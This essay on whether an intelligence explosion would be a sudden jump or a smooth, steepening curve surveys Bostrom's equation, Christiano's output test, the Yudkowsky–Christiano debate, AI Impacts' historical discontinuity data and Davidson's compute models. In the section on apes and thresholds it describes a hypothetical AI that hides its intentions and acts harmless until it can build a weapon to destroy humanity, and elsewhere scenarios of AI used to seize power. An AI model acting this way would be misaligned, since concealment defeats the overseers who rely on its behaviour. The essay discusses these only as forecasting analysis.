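# Would an intelligence explosion be a sudden jump or a smooth, steepening curve?

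## Why a sudden jump and a fast takeoff are different things

An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability caused by AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that human intelligence "would be left far behind". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

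An intelligence explosion depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is a better AI researcher than the one before. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include a laboratory where humans still do nearly all the research and AI helps with the code, as well as a feedback loop that speeds up progress a little and then dies out. So by his definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but it need not lead to an explosion.

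Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People have argued for years about whether it would be "fast" or "slow", but they have used those words to mean different things. Somebody who predicts a fast takeoff may mean that it will take days, that progress will leap ahead in one step, or that progress will keep speeding up, and any of these can happen without the others.

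### Duration, breaks and acceleration

A takeoff's duration is the calendar time it takes. A break is a point where progress suddenly jumps away from its earlier trend. Acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a break. A takeoff could last two weeks and be smooth, or it could start with a jump and then continue for thirty years at the old pace.

Of these, the break most needs a definition, because even a smooth curve looks like a staircase if it is measured rarely enough. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, which searches the history of technology for clues about AI, defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. In a worked example from the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015),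 a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until an invention took it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of ten to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive.

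Two hypothetical futures for AI illustrate the difference, with progress measured in years' worth at the old rate. In the first, a single advance delivers three years of progress overnight, and the field then continues at the old rate. In the second, progress never jumps, but its pace doubles every year. If the pace after *t* years is 2^t times the old one, total progress by then is (2^t − 1)/ln 2 years' worth.

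| Years elapsed | Jump of three years, then the old trend | Smooth curve, pace doubling yearly | Pace on the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 2× |
| 2 | 5 | 4.3 | 4× |
| 3 | 6 | 10.1 | 8× |
| 5 | 8 | 44.7 | 32× |

After two years the jump is still ahead, with 5 years of progress to the smooth curve's 4.3. The smooth curve overtakes it within the next three months, and after three years it has reached 10.1 years of progress to the jump's 6. Anyone watching only for a sudden break would have raised the alarm in the scenario that had made less progress by the end of the third year.

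Breaks are harder to tell from acceleration in real data, because the size of a break depends on which trend one extrapolates. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in record ship size. AI Impacts also tried a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend. A break and an acceleration sometimes happen together. A superconducting compound discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum superconducting temperature, and the yearly gain in that temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

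Recursive self-improvement by itself is a reason to expect acceleration. Because each round goes only a little faster than the last, AI Impacts concludes that such a loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity". But if the loop sped up enough, soon enough, it would feel much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that the discussion has moved from fast versus slow to continuous versus discontinuous. Progress can count as continuous even if the time between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI is short. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the use of "slow" to mean "smooth", since a smooth takeoff might well happen sooner than a sudden one. That seems right, because if weaker systems are already speeding up research, strong ones may arrive sooner.

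### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult with the usual reference works and technology. It ends when the machine reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity.

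To work out which class is likely, Bostrom wrote down a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of effort yields a small gain. Bostrom gives no units and grants that the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone supplies them. It is still useful because it separates two reasons a takeoff might be fast. More effort might go in, or the same effort might start to achieve more.

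The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first, humans supply nearly all of it. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than the project and the rest of the world combined. After that, any gain in intelligence also adds substantially to the effort going into the next gain.

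Suppose that recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and that the system supplies all the effort, devoting its whole intelligence to the job, so that O = I. Then

dI/dt = I/k

Dividing both sides by *I* shows that the percentage growth rate is fixed at 1/*k*, and the solution is exponential growth, I = I₀e^(t/k), where I₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69*k*, but the equation doesn't specify *k*. A thousandfold gain needs about ten doublings, so it takes ten days if each doubling takes a day, and twenty years if each takes two years. The curve has the same shape either way, yet Bostrom would have to call the ten-day takeoff fast and the twenty-year one slow. He thought doubling times might be as short as seconds if the improvements were purely in software, and longer if they required building computers or factories.

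If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that R = k/I, then dI/dt = I²/k and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, which no physical system would do. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, intelligence grows at a constant rate, because self-improvement only offsets the growing difficulty of the problem.

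Bostrom's illustration combines human and machine effort. Humans contribute a constant amount, recalcitrance falls as above, and the AI's capability doubles every 18 months before it can help much. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much as the humans do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI is a thousand times as capable just under 18 months after the crossover. The curve steepens from an ordinary pace of technical progress to an extraordinary one without ever jumping, and the takeoff falls within Bostrom's moderate class.

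Recalcitrance could rise or fall as a system improves. The easiest improvements usually come first, which pushes it up. But Bostrom points to gains that might be readily available to the first human-level system, which would bring it down. If the system can read with real understanding, it could work through a great library in weeks. If money can buy more computers, its owners can run more copies. He also describes a system with two parts, one built from specialised tricks and one capable of general reasoning. The general part improves for a long time without anyone noticing, because the specialised part still gives better answers. Once the general part overtakes it, the whole system starts to improve at the general part's faster pace, even though nobody is putting in more effort. An observer would see performance stay flat and then start to climb, without a jump. A sudden jump would need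 something else, such as one missing insight that takes a system from below human level to far above it with nothing in between.

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. The equation alone can't justify that judgement, because the speed of takeoff depends on how recalcitrance behaves near human level. He acknowledged that the shape of that curve was not yet well known.

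### World output as a gauge

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reproduces this definition. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

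Christiano's slow takeoff would still be fast by everyday standards. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). That is roughly six times the world economy's current rate of about 3%, at which output takes over twenty years to double. A one-year doubling would follow, and Christiano expected the whole process to take only a few years. Bostrom would class a takeoff of that length as moderate, but the comparison is loose because he measures from the arrival of human-level AI, and the four-year doubling might come earlier. Christiano expected that it would, since he thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world. Much of the apparent disagreement between people who say "slow" and people who say "fast" comes from such differences in definition.

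A takeoff can also be fast by Christiano's definition without any break in the curve. If the growth rate of world output starts at 3% and doubles smoothly every year, the first one-year doubling begins about four years in. Output has grown 92% over those four years, just short of the doubling his definition requires for a slow takeoff, so this takeoff counts as fast.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues for watching the "point of no return" instead of world output. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, and he sees little reason why it should coincide with an economic boom. Speeding up the world economy requires companies to design products, build factories and displace incumbents. Taking political or military control might need less time. It might also need less money, if the first very capable systems are too expensive to replace ordinary workers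 but a faction that wants power can afford them.

Christiano's test could mislead in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable AI products have alarmed everyone for years, but deployment lags so far behind invention that economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. The test would class this as fast, although the world had plenty of notice. In another scenario, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system outmanoeuvres its opponents while it is still too expensive to change the economy much, and output later doubles over four years. The test would class this as slow, although the contest was over long before output doubled.

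Kokotajlo also gives a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to have followed much the same path since antiquity. A commenter replied that the signs were visible in the right countries, such as Britain, where the population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but kept the rest of his objection.

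*A slow takeoff might still look fast* also explains that a sector that starts tiny can grow steadily for years before it noticeably affects the total. If human workers produce 100 units a year and AI adds output that triples annually, passing through 1.2, 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300, the total goes 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but most of the increase in the total comes in the last two years.

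Christiano used this model in a reply there. He said a tripling is almost exactly on his boundary, because the last step is a one-year doubling and the four years before it also bring a doubling if human output grows somewhat. He believed AI output was then growing faster than that, but he also expected people and AI together to produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which would spread the boom over a longer period. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%, nearly all of it in worlds close to the boundary. He added that the result might depend on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. If so, the test is not much use for cases near the boundary.

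Economic output has merits as a measure of takeoff speed for the more distant cases. Statisticians already estimate it, and the estimates go back a long way. AI Impacts could therefore look for precedents, and found only two apparent cases of anything faster than "slow" (scaled to the longer doubling times of the past). Both were before 3000 BC, and one rests on very sparse records. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures gave warning, whether the AI systems were diverse, whether people were alarmed, whether many projects shared the progress, and whether the world had already become strange. These conditions are closer to what people care about, but he concedes that nobody could score them precisely. Output is a fair test of Christiano's central claim, that weaker AI will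 transform the economy before much stronger AI exists. It would be a poor warning sign, because the figures for a year come out after the year is over, and a year is the interval in dispute.

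## The case for a jump and the case for continuity

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how quickly AI would change the world. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution. Good gears made the steam engine possible, the steam engine made the railway possible, and decades later the world was very different, though it hadn't industrialised at any single moment. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks dated now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

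The case for gradual change doesn't need uploads, and Christiano rebuilt it in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The core of it is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one will be almost as useful, with almost the same effect on economic growth and military power.
3. So the world will already have changed radically when the most powerful systems arrive.

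Christiano supports this with an economic argument. If it is worth spending some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. He expects investors to notice that earlier opportunity.

Yudkowsky went through the essay heading by heading in 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. He made three main arguments in the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021): humans achieve vastly more than apes although their brains are nearly the same, many technologies are of little use until they cross a threshold, and an AI that improves itself need not keep to the pace people set. He forecast that the world economy would grow at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

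### Is a slightly worse AI almost as useful?

Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's first premise, that a weaker AI will come before the stronger one, but thinks very little follows from it. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. Christiano needs the weaker AI to come years earlier, but the premise would be just as true if the gap were five days.

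He rejects the second premise. A system can contain 95% of a technology and have much less than 10% of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

The AI's situation can also have thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because it would probably get caught if it didn't, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to look harmless for a year. Its abilities grow smoothly throughout, but outside observers would see a quiet year followed by a catastrophe.

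Christiano answers that big jumps mostly happen where few people are working. A lone project can gain enormously from one good trick, but the leading projects in a crowded field have already used the easy ones. The Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, trains, solar panels or almost anything else, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. Even the atomic bomb was built by a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

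Yudkowsky doubts that the money will go to the right projects. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something that people could know but few do. A trillion dollars might be going into AI in general while the prototype that matters gets little of it. Somebody could then spend a billion dollars on that prototype before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano thinks this unlikely, but he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total AI research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within one year. So part of their disagreement is about how research money is distributed, which people can check over time.

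### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the chimpanzee. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. Evolution can't have added very many genes since the human and chimpanzee lines split, so he infers that a small change to a chimp-like design can produce a huge range of abilities at once.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for those abilities. A chimp gets little benefit from being slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge, so easy improvements in these areas could go unused for a very long time. AI companies want useful systems and will take such improvements as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because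 nobody had been trying to sell anything.

Yudkowsky thinks this misses what the example shows. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He infers that some small changes to a mind can greatly expand what it can do, and that AI developers might make such a change too. He seems right that this is possible. But developers might first build weaker systems that transform the economy, and Yudkowsky grants that some kinds of AI might follow the smoother path.

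The two men also disagree about what the step was. Christiano thinks it was mostly more neurons. He suspects that the important changes began long before humans, because brains were already growing unusually fast in primates and birds, and chimps are exceptionally clever animals. He estimated that chimps are roughly as intelligent as the effect of brain size among humans would predict, about four standard deviations below the human average. Yudkowsky called this blatantly false. He argued that if size were enough, elephants should have reached human intelligence first, since their brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

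Yudkowsky concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms than dinosaurs or elephants, so extra brain tissue benefited them more. But he conceded that about 95% of those algorithms should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimps. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for one decisive late improvement in algorithms, though it still supports his broader point that returns to intelligence can rise steeply.

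The timing of human evolution is awkward for Christiano. The step from chimps to humans took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Astral Codex Ten scaled those 500 million years to the history of AI since 1955, which turns seven million years into about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so on that timescale a transition made entirely of small steps would still be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, and nobody has a good reason to think that AI and evolution move at proportional speeds.

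### Would weaker AI show up in economic output?

Yudkowsky doubts that weaker AI would double world output even if it were very useful, because governments wouldn't let it. People can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the wait is for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour changes little. An AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. He thinks that even if a company had the technology for a true self-driving car, the world might end a few years before the company got approval to sell it.

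Christiano and Cotra think Yudkowsky is looking at the wrong industries, because explosive growth would start with factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would block all of these. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips and nobody had stopped it. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that if AI helped computer production quadruple from 2.5% of the world economy, he would see that as part of a runaway process, even though world output would rise by only about 10%.

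By the end of their first conversation, Christiano had realised that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to suddenly produce a hugely profitable product, only that someone might suddenly produce a system that could end the world. This makes economic evidence less helpful for deciding between their views than it looks. Christiano predicts years of smooth growth in AI revenue, but Yudkowsky's view allows for that too. A surge in economic output before any catastrophe would support Christiano's view, and Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the start of what Christiano predicted.

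### Chess engines and AlphaGo

Games offer a better test because game-playing programs have ratings. Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it contained only a small amount of new AI technology but broke the trend in performance.

Christiano reviewed the progress of Go programs with him. From 1980 to 2015, the programs improved by about one "stone" a year, a unit based on the handicaps players give each other. By 2012 they played at the level of a strong amateur. Four years later the first AlphaGo was four or five stones better, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. On these figures AlphaGo was close to the old trend, and Christiano judged that beating the best human was not a big discontinuity.

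A later version, AlphaGo Zero, was a bigger problem for him. He first put it at five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated using Elo, the rating system used in chess. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year, so the field had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of schedule. Adjusting for faster hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings reduced this to seven to nine years, but his final best guess was ten. He admitted that this was "a lot bigger than 5". AI Impacts calls a break moderate once it reaches ten years.

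Progress in chess looks smoother. AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Christiano warned that the list he was using ended with the first programs to evaluate positions with neural networks, so it might not show their full effect.

Christiano attributes the difference between Go and chess to effort. Very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it, while chess had attracted much more work. If that is right, AI research should behave more like chess as investment grows. Yudkowsky replies that people can always find a smooth line after the event. He didn't recall the AI field announcing a year beforehand that it was about to beat the champions, and skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee.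 Christiano's graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before the match, so he hadn't drawn the trend to fit the result. But few people used the trend to forecast the match, so it is weaker evidence of predictability than a successful forecast would have been.

### What happened with other technologies

To avoid relying on favourite examples, AI Impacts searched for technologies that might have progressed in jumps, using its own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. It then chose measures for which it could find historical data, which gave 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production.

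Of those trends, 20 had at least one break of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Many of these breaks came in records too patchy for anyone to be sure of the earlier trend. Twelve trends (32%) had a break of a century or more that the researchers judged to be a clear departure from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these clear breaks, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

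The group treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because it picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Some trends covered short periods, though, and may have had breaks that the researchers missed. The figure also refers to a break at any time in the period studied, which was often centuries long, so it should not be read as the chance of a large jump in AI. The average trend had about one large, clear break per thousand years, which implies about a 3% chance of one in any particular 30-year period.

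In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked at why the large breaks happened, and thresholds were a recurring explanation. Aircraft, for example, improved step by step, but the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped when their range reached the width of the ocean. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, after 16 years of getting faster, and the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

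Intercontinental missiles are a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, which was far faster than any plane. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, because the width of the Atlantic set a known threshold. Forecasters have no known threshold for AI, because nobody knows what score on an AI test corresponds to the ability to take over AI research.

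Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph sped up short messages by the equivalent of more than 2,000 years of earlier progress, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they caused more destruction per dollar. A large jump can also have limited effects. The George Washington Bridge didn't transform the world, though it beat the previous record span by more than 500 metres, over a century of progress at the earlier rate of 3.8 metres a year (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*).

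So the history supports Christiano's view that large breaks are rare and Yudkowsky's account of how they can happen. AI Impacts has seen no convincing argument that AI is more likely to make a large jump than other technologies, though it considers the question open.

### Does self-improvement need a threshold to cause a jump?

Yudkowsky could object that none of those technologies improved themselves. Christiano answers in his essay that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky replied, "Oh, come on", and gave the analogy of a nuclear reactor, whose multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A tiny increase in that factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

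Suppose that each AI improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size in the next round. If *k* is 0.999, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000 times the first one, and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.001, it never stops. Yudkowsky is right that this tiny difference in *k* changes the outcome. But at 1.001 each round is only 0.1% bigger than the last, so doubling the size of a round takes 693 rounds. A reactor can get through that many rounds quickly because each one is so short. For AI, the speed depends on the generation time, the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Doubling takes 58 years if the generation time is a month, and less than 12 hours if it is a minute.

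Crossing the threshold therefore produces a jump only if the rounds are very short or *k* rises well above one.

The same is true if one looks at how much of the research AI does. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* imagines AI doing 1% of the work of creating a new AI, then 2%, 5%, 50% and eventually all of it. As a rough model, suppose that AI does its share instantly and humans do the rest at their old speed. Then the pace of research is 1/(1 − AI's share):

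| AI's share of the work | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× |
| 5% | 1.05× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |

The pace of research rises very steeply near the end, but it doesn't jump as long as AI's share grows gradually enough. If the share went from 50% to 99% in a week, research would become fifty times faster in that week. A sudden break would require some reason for AI's share, or its effect, to leap like that.

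Cotra traced the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano to the time an AI would need to reach superintelligence on its own, which all three called the time to "foom". This time is infinite for a weak enough system, which would never get there. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects it to drop from infinity to something small, while Christiano expects it to drop to something large and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. His natural guess was that the time halves each year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needs two years, and the slower AI would have finished long before then.

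A jump would be more plausible if AI research did not divide into parts, so that an AI was nearly useless at it until it could do the whole job. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, because in some laboratories interns probably do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some of it. *AGI is not a milestone* argues more broadly that no capability threshold has any particular significance, and that comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons leads to bad predictions.

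A leap could also come from one new design. Yudkowsky said it would count in his favour if existing systems stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture to get much further. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was a change of that kind. But Christiano thought the design it replaced, with routine fixes, was only about three times less efficient at modelling language. In their first conversation, Yudkowsky had said that the decisive design might not stand out on popular tests at first, and might improve much faster on tasks that few people were tracking. That is possible, but it makes his view hard to test in advance.

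AI's abilities can also change suddenly while its scores improve smoothly. The early GPT models' scores at predicting text mostly stayed on trend, but the writer Gwern pointed out that nobody could have told from those scores which abilities would appear, or when. Christiano said he was happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred. Yudkowsky didn't think he knew much about how such measures would change before the end.

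Finally, people could cause the jump themselves. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began using it. By then, AI might be able to do most of the work, so its share of the research could rise suddenly from almost nothing to most of it.

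## How strongly AI-run research would speed itself up

Bostrom's equation shows what the speed of a takeoff depends on, but it has no numbers. In 2023 Tom Davidson, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to supply some with a method borrowed from growth economists, who already had models of how research effort turns into better technology.

### Davidson's model

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the calculations, effective compute rises tenfold without anybody buying a chip. For the largest training run at any given time,

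effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

He assumes that enough effective compute, used roughly as AI companies use it now, would produce AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could do it profitably after at most a year of reorganisation, whether or not they do. Automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year. This takeoff covers an earlier period than Bostrom's, which begins with a machine at human level. Davidson thought that going from AI that matches professionals at everything to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

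The length of the takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that the 100% system would take 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He first estimated the growth without any help from AI. Human research and rising budgets would multiply the effective compute of the largest training run by a little over three each year, reaching a 10,000-fold increase in eight years. A fuller simulation that included more bottlenecks, still without help from AI, gave a takeoff of about 12 years.

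He then let the AI in the simulation do research. It takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. This speeds up work on both software and chips, and it raises economic output, so there is more money for research and training runs. With the same best guesses, this feedback shortens the takeoff from 12 years to about five.

Since every input is uncertain, Davidson also ran the simulation with many combinations of inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. One in ten lasted less than 0.8 years, and one in ten lasted more than 12.5. In many of the shortest takeoffs, the gap was small and companies crossed it quickly by moving a much larger share of the world's chips into one training run. In other short takeoffs, AI was already doing much of the AI research when the takeoff began.

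Davidson's simulations don't test whether there would be a sudden jump, because he assumed that AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort. But they show that a takeoff might finish within a year even without a jump. When he adjusted the results by eye to allow for jumps, and for delays in training and deploying AI, his median stayed at three years but the range widened. He put a 10% chance on less than about four months and a 10% chance on more than 20 years.

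### Returns to software research

The fastest feedback loop might involve software alone, because improving software doesn't require building new chip factories. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a world where AI systems do all the research on AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but further improvements get harder to find.

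They illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which takes two AIs three months, and the third needs 18, which takes four AIs four and a half months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If each takes exactly twice as many, every doubling takes two months.

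The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the one before, but there are also twice as many AIs to do it, so the pace holds steady. When *r* is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress keeps speeding up on fixed hardware. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down, though it might still be uncomfortably fast for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software efficiency improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

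Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, using the number of researchers as its measure of effort, and got 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were:

| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
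| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson think such figures are too low for AI as a whole, because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Including either might double the estimate of *r*, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments and the AIs in this scenario would not. That range allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. The adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so whether *r* exceeds 1 depends heavily on judgement.

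Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns this into a forecast. The forecast starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to be only about eight times as fast, partly because the AIs would have no more computing power for experiments than the humans had. Their median estimate of *r* is 1.2, and they assume it falls towards zero as software approaches its physical limits.

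They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years is about the time it took to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT.

The 60% figure depends only partly on self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. If software improves at eight times its old pace, it delivers four years' worth of overall progress in a year, even without speeding up further. Fitting ten years' worth into one year is much harder and usually requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time.

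In the main simulation all the AIs start work at once, so the pace of progress changes abruptly, but a version that phases them in gradually leads to much the same conclusions. Here too the paper assumes smooth trends, and it describes the whole analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Shorter doublings without a break

A simple equation shows what acceleration of this kind looks like:

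dA/dt = kA^p

*A* is the level of AI capability, *k* is a constant, and *p*, the growth exponent, determines how the pace of progress depends on *A*. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential. Suppose *p* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Doubling *A* makes progress 2^1.5, or about 2.83, times as fast. In the second doubling, *A* has to rise by twice as much as in the first, so it takes 2/2.83, or about 71%, as long, which is about 4.2 months.

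The next doublings therefore take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months, and all the later ones together take about 5. The formula reaches infinity after 20.5 months. Until then the curve is smooth and follows A = A₀/(1 − t/20.5)², where *t* is in months and A₀ is the starting level. Capability is about 6 times its starting level after 12 months, 68 times after 18 months and 1,800 times after 20 months. Someone who measured it only at 12 and 20 months would find a 300-fold increase and could easily mistake it for a jump.

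The exponent *p* differs from *r*, although both have their threshold at 1. If doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of useful research, then p = 2 − 1/r. In the example above, *r* is 2.

| *r* | *p* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Next three doublings if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 |
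| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |
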